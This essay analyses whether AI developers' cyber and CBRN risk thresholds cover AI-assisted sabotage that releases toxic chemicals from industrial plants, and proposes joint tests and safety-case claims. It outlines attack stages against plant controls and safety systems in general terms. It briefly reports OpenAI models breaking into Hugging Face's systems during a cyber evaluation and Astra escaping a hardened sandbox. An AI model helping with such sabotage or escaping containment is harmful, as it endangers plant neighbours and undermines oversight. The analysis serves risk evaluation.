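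The Frontier Model Forum also focuses on hacking when it moves from threat models to evidence. It lists five abilities that may indicate that a model has crossed a cyber threshold: planning an attack, discovering a zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, gaining greater privileges within a system, and attacking a hardened target autonomously. An attack on a plant might require all five, but a developer could measure them all without learning whether a model can make a chemical process fail dangerously.

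The Forum's historical examples may have encouraged this. For worst-case scenarios, it suggests studying catastrophes such as NotPetya and the Morris Worm, which spread between computers and did their damage on those computers. Stuxnet would have been a better precedent for physical harm. The Forum also suggests that companies consider linking each threat model explicitly to specific tests. A developer that doesn't do this can include a destructive attack on infrastructure in its threat model without having a test that covers the physical damage.

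Developers have a practical reason to define thresholds this way. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it can find or build tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A tester can check whether an exploit works, but cannot stage a chemical release at a working plant. The exploit test is a reasonable proxy if hacking is the step that stops most attackers, but a poor one if many people could get in and few would then know how to cause the harm.

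OpenAI's High level has a similar problem, though its wording is less restrictive. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, objects that the level requires "automating", when AI might massively boost human attackers before it automates their work. But the level covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including by" automating them, so a model could in principle qualify in another way, such as by supplying process knowledge that attackers lack. However, OpenAI's concern at this level is the volume of attacks, and a single carefully prepared attack on one plant adds little to that volume.

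The best reply is that these abilities tend to develop together. A general-purpose model that understands chemical engineering well enough to sabotage a plant is probably also good at programming, and so at hacking. If so, the second imaginary model will seldom exist, and a hacking test will usually give warning in time. This is a reasonable guess about the largest general models, but a less safe one about a model specialised in engineering. Even where it holds, it shows only that the model will cross the hacking threshold, and the safeguards that follow may still protect only against hacking.

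### Whether stopping the intrusion is enough

Someone who holds that the cyber domain covers the release can accept all of this and answer that safeguards against hacking are what is needed. An outsider has to get into the plant's network before he can operate a valve. If the model refuses to help him break in, he will never reach the stage where process knowledge would be useful, so it does not matter that nobody tested the model on chemistry.

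The Frontier Model Forum recommends a general form of this reasoning. Security specialists describe a cyberattack as a kill chain, the sequence of steps an attacker must complete. The Forum advises developers to find the steps that most obstruct attackers and focus on preventing a model from making those easier, because blocking any one step is enough to stop the attack.

The argument works well for the hypothetical attacker, who relies on the model to enter the network. It also covers some of what an attacker might do inside the plant, since a cyber monitor should flag a request for code like Triton's even if it wasn't designed to recognize industrial equipment such as relief valves.

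OpenAI, at least, already has safeguards in place. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and says it has strengthened its protections with each launch since. These include training models to refuse, automated classifiers for detecting misuse, and investigation after the fact. None of them requires OpenAI to know whether an intruder intends to steal customer records or cause a toxic release.

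However, this argument holds only if the attacker needs the model for the intrusion. An insider, or a specialist who takes over a network from the group that broke in, could ask a model only about the industrial process. OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra must stop malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or carrying out end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. A question about how a reactor behaves when it loses cooling falls under neither requirement.

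Other protections might still catch the request. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra acts more safely than its predecessor when asked to help plan a violent attack. That should help if the attacker says what he wants. But an engineer could ask much the same question during ordinary safety work, and a model that refused all such questions would be of little use to the people who keep plants safe.

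OpenAI's thresholds refer to hardened targets, and the Frontier Model Forum notes the same emphasis in several other frameworks. But some plant owners leave controllers open to the internet, as the attacks on US water utilities in July 2026 showed. A model could fall well short of both of OpenAI's thresholds and still be able to reach such a controller.

A defender of the view might answer that an attacker can reach an exposed controller without AI, so the model adds little. That is true of the intrusion, but it undermines the argument for stopping the attacker there. If getting in is easy, the main remaining obstacle is knowing how to cause a release, and safeguards against hacking do not restrict access to that knowledge.

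The argument also fits skilled attackers poorly. The Frontier Model Forum observes that most frameworks focus on low-skilled people and generally contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced groups, though these may be able to do the greatest harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception. A group like the one behind Triton can probably break in without a chatbot, and would gain more from a model with knowledge of the plant.

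Developers' assumptions about the harm also influence how strongly they protect a model from theft. Google recommends the same level of security for models that cross its cyber and CBRN thresholds, but gives different reasons. For CBRN, it cites the difficulty of building defences. For cyber, it argues that automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen model, so the benefits of stronger security would probably not justify slowing innovation. This argument is plausible for software that its owner can patch overnight. It is less plausible for a plant that has to schedule an outage weeks ahead to install an update, and adapting after an attack would not reverse any deaths it caused.

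Google also has a lower "tracked" level for CBRN attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm, but no equivalent for cyber. A release too small to count as severe could therefore fall under the tracked level for CBRN but under no level for cyber. Google says it may add such levels for other risks as its threat modelling develops.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI's decision to place GPT-6 Astra at Critical shows how it applies that level, whose rationale mentions industrial systems. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

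OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run. Astra was one reason. Another was that, in July, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

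OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In practice, it stopped some work and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted the large run on 28 August and confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. It began releasing Astra on 3 September, after concluding that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

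Those safeguards would hinder many people who wanted to attack a plant. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. It applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered risky. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses.

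OpenAI's reasons for Astra's Critical rating, published on 1 September, were benchmarks of exploit development and expert-led tests in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI did not mention industrial systems, such as a programmable logic controller (PLC) or an SIS, or any physical process. Its later model GPT-6 Cyber also received a Critical rating, and the findings reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* were in the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel.

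OpenAI's approach here was proper, because a model has to meet only one of the two conditions for Critical, and flaws in browsers and operating systems are good evidence for the first. These flaws also matter to industrial plants, since engineers program controllers from ordinary computers. It is less certain how far the results extend to other critical systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test on real software and hardware in which Astra improved on its predecessor but left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved.

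Still, OpenAI placed Astra at the highest level of its cyber domain without publicly reporting any test of the industrial harm it gives as a reason for having that level. If Astra had been just as good at exploits but useless at engineering, the published case for the designation would have been the same. The resulting safeguards help against attacks on industrial plants because those attacks usually involve hacking.

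OpenAI could change this by including the cyber thresholds in the revision of its Preparedness Framework that it promised in August. It seems not to have replaced them by mid-November, since its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still has sections on tracked categories and on whether the models have reached Critical in cybersecurity.

The next day OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal use and outside release. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they include training models without an internet connection and being able to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These measures concern how OpenAI contains its own models. Similarly, the company says its new framework is meant to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and to reflect what future models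 can do and where they operate. OpenAI could achieve both aims without changing its cyber thresholds, whose rationale includes industrial systems but whose trigger covers only hacking.

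## The view that chemical releases belong to the CBRN domain

On this view, the victims' injuries should decide the domain, so a toxic release belongs to CBRN whether the attacker caused it by computer or by hand. The people killed in the hypothetical attack would die of poisoning, and doctors would treat the survivors much like people exposed to a chemical weapon.

Classifying attacks by the injury they cause would also help address threats that safeguards against hacking miss, such as an insider who asks a model only how to make a chemical process dangerous, or a saboteur who attacks without using a computer. If the CBRN domain covered toxic releases, developers would have a reason to consider these people's requests.

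Some published definitions of CBRN risk are wide enough to support this view. The thresholds that trigger safeguards are much narrower.

### The EU definition and OpenAI's version of it

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, defines CBRN risk as the risk of enabling CBRN "attacks or accidents". Its examples include a model that makes it much easier for malicious people to design, develop, acquire, release, distribute or use "related weapons or materials", or that makes the result much more damaging.

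This wording comes almost unchanged from the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the AI Act. The Code is voluntary, and 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers who follow the Code must always assess four "specified" risks: CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

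The *Code of Practice* defines the CBRN risk as "enabling chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents". It defines cyber offence as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems (e.g. critical infrastructure)". Each definition then lists activities that a model might make easier or more harmful. The CBRN list runs from design to the "release, distribution, and use of related weapons or materials". The cyber list covers only stages of hacking: "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling". So only the CBRN list includes the release of a chemical, which is the event that would poison people near a plant.

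OpenAI made two small changes. It dropped critical infrastructure from the cyber definition, leaving only "critical systems", and it introduced the CBRN list with "such as" instead of the Code's "includes". The Code's glossary defines "including", and by extension "includes", to mean that the items that follow are a minimum. A developer that signs the Code therefore can't dismiss the release of materials as a mere example. OpenAI doesn't define "such as" in this way, but it presents its framework as meeting the Code, so the change may be only stylistic.

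### Whether "related materials" include a plant's own chemicals

The plain wording of the definition favours including chemical releases. It refers to "weapons or materials", so a material need not be a weapon to count. "Release" is the ordinary word for gas escaping from a tank. The reference to accidents also suggests that the experts were thinking of harm that can occur without anyone building a weapon.

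The definition can also be read more narrowly. Design, development, acquisition, release, distribution and use are roughly the stages in the life of a weapon, and "related" may limit the materials to those a weapon-maker would want, such as pathogens, uranium or the ingredients of a nerve agent. The accident could then be a leak from the weapon-maker's laboratory. On this reading, the solvent or refrigerant in an ordinary factory would not be a CBRN material, just as the petrol in a car would not be.

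The wider reading is better because the definition doesn't exclude chemicals that someone else made for a lawful purpose. A developer could therefore apply the definition to the plant, but a threat modeller who specialises in nerve agents and pathogens may not think of a factory when reading it.

The Code also does not require a developer to choose between CBRN and cyber. A large, sophisticated intrusion at a chemical plant could meet both definitions, and signatories must develop scenarios for each risk they identify. A developer's CBRN and cyber teams could therefore start from the same attack and examine different parts of it.

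If neither definition fitted, the Code would still give a developer reason to consider a release at the plant. Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four specified ones, and the examples they draw on include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure. The Code also lists the ability to control physical systems as a possible source of risk. But an additional risk counts as systemic only if, among other things, it has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the supply chain. A developer could argue that a release at one plant does neither. It could not avoid assessing the release on those grounds if the release counted as CBRN, because developers must always assess the specified risks.

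The Code's rules for reporting serious incidents come closer to classifying incidents by the injury they cause. A signatory must make an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. An AI-assisted attack on a chemical plant could fall under all four headings, and nobody would have to classify it as either a cyberattack or a chemical attack. However, these rules apply only after an incident, so they do not specify what a developer should test before releasing a model.

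### The argument from the Chemical Weapons Convention

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, provides a legal argument for the wider reading. It defines a toxic chemical as one whose chemical action on living things can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming or medicine, and the types and quantities held fit that purpose. This rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, allows the treaty to cover substances that are not on any list of weapons while leaving the chemical industry free to operate.

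In the hypothetical case, the gas in the tank is not a chemical weapon while the plant's owner holds it for production. But if the attacker releases it to poison people, he uses a toxic chemical for a purpose the treaty prohibits, and it seems not to matter that he did not make it. On this argument, a developer that excludes the release from the CBRN domain because the chemical was industrial relies on a distinction that the main treaty on chemical weapons rejects.

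The criterion matters in practice for chlorine, a common industrial chemical that is used to treat water, among other things, and is not on the treaty's schedules of controlled chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty, nevertheless found that chlorine was a weapon when attackers used it in Syria. But those attackers put the chlorine in containers and delivered it to a target, whereas the plant attacker would leave the chemical in place and use the plant itself as the means of delivery.

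That difference matters more for some of the treaty's prohibitions than for others. The treaty bans producing, acquiring, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. The plant attacker produces and stockpiles nothing, and gaining control of a valve probably doesn't count as acquiring a chemical. The ban on use applies to him much more clearly, because a person can use a chemical he does not own.

A more serious difficulty for the view that the injury should decide the domain is that the treaty's definition depends on purpose. Suppose an attacker who wants to stop production and demand a ransom causes a release by mistake. The victims are just as badly poisoned, but the attacker did not intend the chemical as a weapon. An intruder's intentions can also be hard to establish afterwards, as with Triton. In such cases, the Code's reference to accidents supports the view better than the treaty does.

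The treaty also binds states, which must extend its prohibitions to people under their jurisdiction, and it does not specify how an AI company should organise its tests. It supports a wide reading of "chemical attack", but a developer may have good reasons to define its own threshold more narrowly. California's AI law, which OpenAI's framework is also meant to satisfy, has a CBRN clause that refers to a weapon and does not mention accidents.

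### How the thresholds narrow the definition

The Code leaves each signatory to decide what level of risk is acceptable. Companies usually do so by setting levels of model ability, and these levels cover much less than the Code's description of the domain.

| Developer and level | What trips the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (tier 2 in the newer framework) | Meaningful help for a novice, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |
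| OpenAI, Critical (tier 3) | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat; or, with tools and equipment, completing the full production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human help |
| Google, tracked level | Uplift for people with low to medium resources in reference scenarios, creating a material risk of CBRN attacks that do significant but not severe harm |
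| Google, critical level | Uplift for the same people in reference scenarios, adding expected harm at severe scale |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* introduces the category with a concern about "creating and using" biological or chemical weapons, but its High threshold covers only creating threats. The harm it names at that level is more frequent "biological or chemical terror events" by groups outside government, using known threats. A deliberate chemical release from a factory could be such an event, so the stated harm is wider than the ability that triggers safeguards, as with OpenAI's cyber thresholds.

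OpenAI describes the category in terms of research, development, skill-building and help with laboratory work, none of which resembles changing the settings of a running plant. An assessor might still say that a person who makes a safe tank dangerous has created a chemical threat, but this would stretch OpenAI's description.

The Critical level fits the release even less well. OpenAI compares a novel threat to a new agent in the US government's most dangerous class of biological agents, which kill a high proportion of their victims and spread easily. Toxic gas does not pass from person to person. The other route to Critical, in which a model completes the full production cycle with laboratory equipment, is explicitly biological. A model could therefore be extremely good at causing industrial releases and have no plausible way to reach Critical.

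OpenAI's newer framework starts from the Code's definition but adopts these thresholds as its tiers. Under the Code, the risk includes making it much easier to release materials, but a model that did so without helping anyone create a threat would remain in OpenAI's lowest CBRN tier. OpenAI also consults experts, monitors how people use its models and makes a holistic judgement, so an expert could point out the risk of a release from a chemical plant. However, nothing in the tiers would support that objection.

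Google's wording could more easily cover a chemical release. Its CBRN domain includes help with the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of a threat, and an attacker who releases a plant's gas would be executing one. But both of its CBRN levels apply only to uplift in "reference scenarios", and the part of the framework that sets the levels does not describe any. A reader therefore cannot tell whether Google's threshold covers the hypothetical attack. The threshold already covers it if one of the scenarios is a release from an industrial site, but not if they all begin with someone making an agent.

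Google may have good reason to keep the details private, since a list of its most worrying scenarios would also interest attackers. It could still say in general terms whether any of them involves chemicals already at an industrial site. Its cyber threshold doesn't refer to set scenarios, so an assessor applying it has more freedom to consider an unusual attack.

### What chemical evaluations measure

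A chemical weapons evaluation tests whether a model can help someone through the difficult stages of making a weapon. The questions broadly concern how to acquire materials, synthesise an agent, and find out why a step failed. Troubleshooting is important because written instructions seldom cover everything an experienced chemist knows. At tier 2, as OpenAI describes it, the model gives help similar to talking with an expert. A non-specialist would struggle to find this help online or in manuals, and it allows them to solve problems.

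Someone who attacks a chemical plant can skip these stages. The plant's owner has already bought or made the chemical, usually in far larger amounts than a small group could produce, and employs people to keep the equipment working. A model that refused every question about synthesis would therefore not hinder this attacker.

An attacker needs knowledge of the industrial process and some idea of whether the release would reach people. Only the question of who would be exposed has much in common with chemical weapons. Chemical weapons specialists understand how toxic substances spread and what exposure does to the body, so they could judge the consequences of a release better than a cyber team could. They would not necessarily know whether a particular fault could cause a release, which is a question for process engineers.

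Even the ordinary chemical questions may have little effect on the final rating. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations, because biological threats could do more harm, and uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. This is reasonable if the concern is the worst possible outcome. As a result, whether safeguards against chemical misuse apply depends partly on a model's score on problems about pathogens.

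For a general-purpose model, the biological proxy may lead to excess caution. A model that knows enough biology to reach High will trigger safeguards for chemistry too, even if its chemistry is weaker, because OpenAI says it will build protections against both kinds of threat. The proxy works badly for a model specialised in chemical engineering, which could be poor at virology but excellent at predicting how a reactor fails. The biological tests would not detect that ability.

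OpenAI gives even less attention to radiological harm, though the argument from injury applies there as well. The Code's reference to radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents would easily cover a cyberattack that released radioactive material from a nuclear site. But the *Preparedness Framework* treats nuclear and radiological risk only as a research category, with no threshold, and the newer framework has no nuclear or radiological tier either. OpenAI explains that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that people trying to build a weapon face physical barriers such as obtaining fissile material. A saboteur at a nuclear site would not face that barrier, because the material is already there.

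### Adding a release scenario

Supporters of this view can accept that current tests do not cover chemical plants and argue that the tests should change. A developer could add one scenario to its CBRN threat model, in which someone deliberately releases a toxic chemical from its owner's site. The CBRN domain already has procedures for handling dangerous information, contacts in government, and staff who understand toxic exposure. Using these would be quicker than creating a new domain.

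The change would be easiest at Google. Its thresholds refer to scenarios without specifying them, so it could add a chemical release without rewording the thresholds. Google reviews the framework at least once a year and says it may update its domains and levels. It could put a scenario with fewer deaths under the tracked level and a worse one under the critical level. The level matters because Google requires a safety case only when a model reaches the critical level.

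OpenAI would have to change the threshold itself, for example by extending "create" to "create or release". It would also need a separate test, because a model's score on biological tests doesn't measure whether it could help someone sabotage a chemical plant. The Code requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk, so the team for this test would need process safety engineers. They could write problems about fictional plants, to avoid using details of any real site, and judge whether a model's answers would help a saboteur.

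Safeguards are harder to design for chemical releases than for chemical weapons, because safety engineers also need to ask how chemical processes fail. Very few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a nerve agent, so a developer can refuse to explain it without affecting many legitimate users. For questions about process failures, a developer might have to rely more on who is asking and on the pattern of requests, for instance by giving verified engineers fuller answers. An insider could still pass the verification.

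Sorting attacks by the injury they cause can also put similar attacks in different domains. Suppose two attackers tamper with the same safety system in the same way. One causes a toxic cloud, and the other causes an explosion that kills people by blast and fire. If the injury decides the domain, only the first attack belongs to CBRN, even though a model would have given both attackers the same help. The attackers themselves might not know in advance which outcome they would cause. Since a developer has to test the model before anyone is hurt, it would do better to test for the shared ability to defeat a plant's protections. A release scenario would help with that only if testers also considered harms other than poisoning, and it would still leave out attacks on dams, railways and power stations, where there may be no toxic material.

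## The view that both domains leave the harm out

On this view, developers today generally don't find out whether their models would help someone cause a chemical release at a plant, even when their cyber rules mention industrial systems and their CBRN definitions mention chemical releases. The cyber thresholds mainly measure hacking skill and the CBRN thresholds mainly measure help with making weapons, but an attack on a plant also depends on engineering that neither measures.

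Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so this section reconstructs it from partial versions. The closest is by David Mussington, who ran infrastructure security at the US agency CISA until January 2024, a job that included protecting high-risk chemical sites. In HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* (2026), he argues that US policy concentrates on models that find software flaws, and he wants a test on industrial control systems to be a policy trigger in its own right.

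Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, makes a related complaint in PostQuantum's *OT Security in the Age of AI Exploits*. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Ivezic objects that almost all the discussion afterwards concerned ordinary IT, and that nobody was talking about programmable logic controllers (PLCs) or safety instrumented systems (SISs). An essay in TIME criticizes some companies for publishing tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but giving no details about chemical or improvised explosive attacks. Mussington and Ivezic do not discuss CBRN thresholds, and the TIME essay is about weapons, so combining the two complaints goes beyond what any of them wrote.

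### Six steps to a release

The hypothetical attack on the chemical plant has six steps. They need not happen in this order, since an attacker may study the process long before entering the network.

| Step | What the attacker has to do | Would a cyber threshold register a model's help? | Would a CBRN threshold register it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Get into the company's network | Yes, if the network is well protected or the model automates the work | No |
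| Movement to OT | Get from the office network to the plant network | Yes, for the same kinds of help | No |
| Control of equipment | Make the controllers carry out his commands | Partly: complex malware counts, but ordinary commands may not | No |
| Process knowledge | Work out which changes would make the process dangerous | Probably not | Probably not, unless the developer's scenarios include industrial sites |
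| Defeat of protection | Stop the SIS from acting, and find a failure that the mechanical devices would not contain | Partly: malware for the SIS counts, but knowing which limit matters does not | Probably not, with the same exception |
| Release | Let the chemical reach people | Microsoft's High level might; OpenAI names this kind of harm but does not measure it | Google's might; OpenAI's probably would not, since the attacker creates nothing |

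Cyber thresholds work best for the first two steps. The next steps are mostly engineering, and CBRN thresholds become relevant, if at all, near the end.

Taking control of equipment does not always involve hacking in the sense that developers test, even though it looks like a cyber matter. Many plants use Modbus, an industrial protocol that cannot check who sent a command. Ivezic points out that an attacker who reaches the plant network may need no exploit, because the device carries out any command that follows the protocol. A test that counts working exploits would not detect a model's help with this kind of attack.

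The CBRN column is mostly empty because of what developers look for. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), their frameworks largely require an uplift study to test whether a model gives non-experts expert-level help that makes a material difference and enables them to reliably produce and deploy a weapon. The plant attacker produces no weapon and may well be an expert, such as a process engineer with a grievance.

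CBRN specialists also tend to picture a shorter route to harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies CBRN risk as linear, with a direct pathway from misuse of a model to an attack. That fits the case of someone who asks a model for help with a nerve agent and then uses the agent. But a cyberattack meant to cause a release from a plant has to get through the operating company's network, controllers and safety system, any of which may stop it.

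### A model below both thresholds

Suppose a software company trains a model to assist chemical engineers. The model can interpret plant drawings and hazard studies, predict how a process will respond to a fault and write good controller code. It is poor at finding software flaws and weak in biology. An attacker buys access to a plant's network from a group that specialises in break-ins, then uses the model for the rest of the attack.

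The developer's cyber evaluators would give this model a low score because it cannot break into a well-protected system, and the CBRN evaluators would do the same because it cannot help a novice make a weapon. Both scores would be correct, yet the model might enable an intruder to cause a release when they could otherwise only stop production.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that, without the model, an attacker has an 80 percent chance of entry, a 50 percent chance of reaching the plant network, a 50 percent chance of controlling the equipment, a 2 percent chance of identifying a dangerous state and a 10 percent chance of defeating the protection. Each figure assumes success at the previous steps, so his overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 1 in 2,500. An engineering model that raised the last two figures to 40 and 30 percent would increase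 his overall chance to 2.4 percent, 60 times the original. A hacking model that made entry and movement to the plant network certain but did nothing else would increase it to only 2.5 times the original.

The result depends on which step is hardest, and Ivezic disagrees with the assumption behind these numbers. He argues that exploit development was always the hardest part of a cyber-physical attack, and that tens of thousands of engineers already understand how a reactor behaves or what happens when someone overrides a safety interlock. If he is right, most of the groups that pose a danger lack hackers, and cyber thresholds measure the right capability.

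Ivezic's argument works for a disgruntled engineer, but less well for criminals or spies who already know how to break in. They could recruit an engineer, but they would have to find one willing to help kill people, and anyone they approached might report them. A model removes that difficulty. Ivezic also concedes that an attacker still needs to know which commands would be dangerous, and that building a weapon like Stuxnet takes much more than an exploit. As the Triton case showed, Dragos thought knowledge of a particular site was harder to get than Ivezic suggests.

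The most capable general models, such as GPT-6 Astra, cross the cyber threshold, so any gap for them would be in the safeguards. The gap in the thresholds matters more for smaller or specialised models, and for models that anyone can download and retrain on industrial material.

An attacker could also combine several systems. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a general-purpose model working with narrower AI tools in a specialised field can make CBRN threats worse. An attack on a plant could become more dangerous in the same way if a general model handled the network and a process simulator predicted the result of each change. Testing each system alone could miss the risk they pose together.

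### From separate domains to a claim of safety

Risk domains would do little harm if developers used them only to divide up work. The gap between them becomes more serious when a developer uses them to argue that a model is safe. Such an argument usually starts from separate findings that the risk in each domain, such as cyber or CBRN, is acceptable, and concludes that the model as a whole is acceptable. Even if every finding is true, that conclusion follows only if the domain assessments together cover every serious path to harm.

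Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give an early example of this structure in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, written at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute. The paper shows how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The top claim in its diagram is that the whole system is safe to release. The level below has one claim per domain, with cyber, CBRN and loss of control as examples, and a claim labelled C1.X that this breakdown is adequate.

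C1.X is the claim that the developer has identified all the major risk domains and that their combined risk is acceptable. Goemans and his colleagues treated this claim as outside the scope of their paper, but suggested that developers support it with assessments by outsiders, including governments, or with standard methods of hazard analysis.

They were right to make the assumption explicit, but C1.X as worded could be true even if a developer had overlooked the attack on the plant. Cyber and CBRN are both on the developer's list of domains, so a reviewer could agree that no major domain is missing. Adding up the risks from each domain would not help, because the release follows a single path across both and neither team has counted it. A better version of C1.X would state that every serious path to harm is tested under at least one domain.

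The template's treatment of cyber risk is similarly limited. Its worked example is a model that helps a person with some technical knowledge find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The proposed tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the participant breaks into a computer system to find a hidden string of text. The template's main text names infrastructure as a target but does not mention physical effects. The template was a 2024 proof of concept with deliberately incomplete examples, so it is evidence of how specialists structured such arguments at the time, but only weak evidence of what any developer does now.

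Goemans and colleagues also propose a shortcut that would fail for the engineering model. They advise developers to test the attacks that require the least sophisticated abilities, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. This is sensible if all abilities fall on a single scale of difficulty. But a model can be very good at process engineering and still fail an apprentice's hacking exercises, so developers cannot use its failure on the easy cyber tests to judge the risk to the plant.

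Under version 3.1 of Google's framework, a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk" for development and deployment. Google reasons that such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to a significant or severe risk scenario. Google chooses its critical levels by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm, so the rule is only as reliable as that analysis. The rule may handle the engineering model correctly if Google's unpublished scenarios include industrial sabotage. Otherwise, the model passes without a safety case, which Google requires only when a model reaches a critical level.

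Outside reviewers have found a similar gap in Google's categories. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that the framework's three broad categories (misuse, AI research and misalignment) do not cover the "complete risk universe". Its example is human misuse combined with a model that pursues its own aims. It does not mention combined cyber and chemical harm, which would fall entirely within misuse.

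Google DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it was aware of its situation and as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The reviewers cast doubt on this argument with one counterexample, the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any stealth. A reviewer could likewise test the claim that severe harm requires a listed capability by looking for one credible path to such harm that needs none of the listed capabilities. The hypothetical release may be such a path, although no real attack has yet completed it.

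Engineers in older industries try to prevent such omissions by starting with hazards, which are potential sources of harm. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety engineering begins this way, whereas the literature on AI safety cases concentrates on the capabilities of models. A team that starts with a toxic release at a plant has to ask how it could happen, and will consider both the hacking and the engineering. The same team may never consider the chemicals if it starts with a model's ability to find zero-day exploits.

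Developers' frameworks describe expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found none with a systematic method for identifying hazards. He argues that without one, nobody can be highly confident that a safety case covers every significant risk. That is a demanding standard, and experts at a good workshop might well think of Triton, but a developer that relies on the workshop can't show an outsider that they did.

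### An OT scenario in the cyber domain

The smallest change would be to add an industrial attack to the cyber tests. Cyber evaluators would give the model access to a simulated plant network and measure how far it got towards making a dangerous change to the plant's process. They would need control engineers to build the simulation and decide what counts as dangerous.

Mussington's proposal is close to this. He wants a public, standard benchmark for industrial control systems, and suggests that governments should move from monitoring to actively supplying defences once a model completes four of seven steps in a realistic scenario. He also wants evaluators to test models inside the best available software for coordinating AI agents, since an attacker would use it. He intends the four-step trigger for governments, but a developer could adopt it as a threshold.

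The main cost is the simulated plant. In May 2026 Mussington wrote that no public cyber range could test groups of AI agents on industrial systems in enough detail. A developer would have to build one or pay a specialist, and a range that models only the network would cost much less than one that also models the chemistry.

The remedy may fail because of that difference in price. A developer could buy the cheaper range, count the network steps and report that it had tested an industrial attack. Even a good range would probably test only a model that acts on its own or helps a hacker, and miss the case of an insider who asks the model a few engineering questions and does the rest by hand.

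### A joint claim for cyber and chemical reviewers

A developer could instead keep both domains and require them to support one claim together. For the hypothetical release, the claim might be:

*Releasing this model with its safeguards does not materially increase the chance that someone causes mass casualties by tampering with the controls of a site that holds toxic chemicals.*

The developer would support it with five findings:

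1. **Consequences.** Chemical specialists have identified which kinds of failure could expose many people, so that the other tests concern the right ones.
2. **Access.** Cyber evaluators have measured how much the model helps an attacker to reach and command the controllers and the SIS.
3. **Process.** Process safety engineers have measured how much it helps him to find a failure that the plant's remaining protection would not contain.
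4. **Whole path.** In a joint exercise on a fictional plant, teams with the model got no materially closer to such a failure than teams without it.
5. **Coverage.** The tests included outsiders, people who had bought access, insiders, and plants with equipment exposed to the internet.

The whole-path exercise is necessary because the effects of modest help at several steps multiply. A model that doubled the attacker's chance of success at each of four steps would raise his overall chance sixteenfold, yet each specialist might still report that the help in his area was small. If the exercise showed a material increase, the developer would have to show that its safeguards removed that increase.

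Much of the method already exists. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes studies in which participants write attack plans with or without a model and specialists grade the results. A joint team could use the same design with a fictional plant and have control engineers and chemists grade each plan together. The study should include participants who are already skilled at hacking or engineering, since a study of novices would leave out the people most likely to succeed in such an attack.

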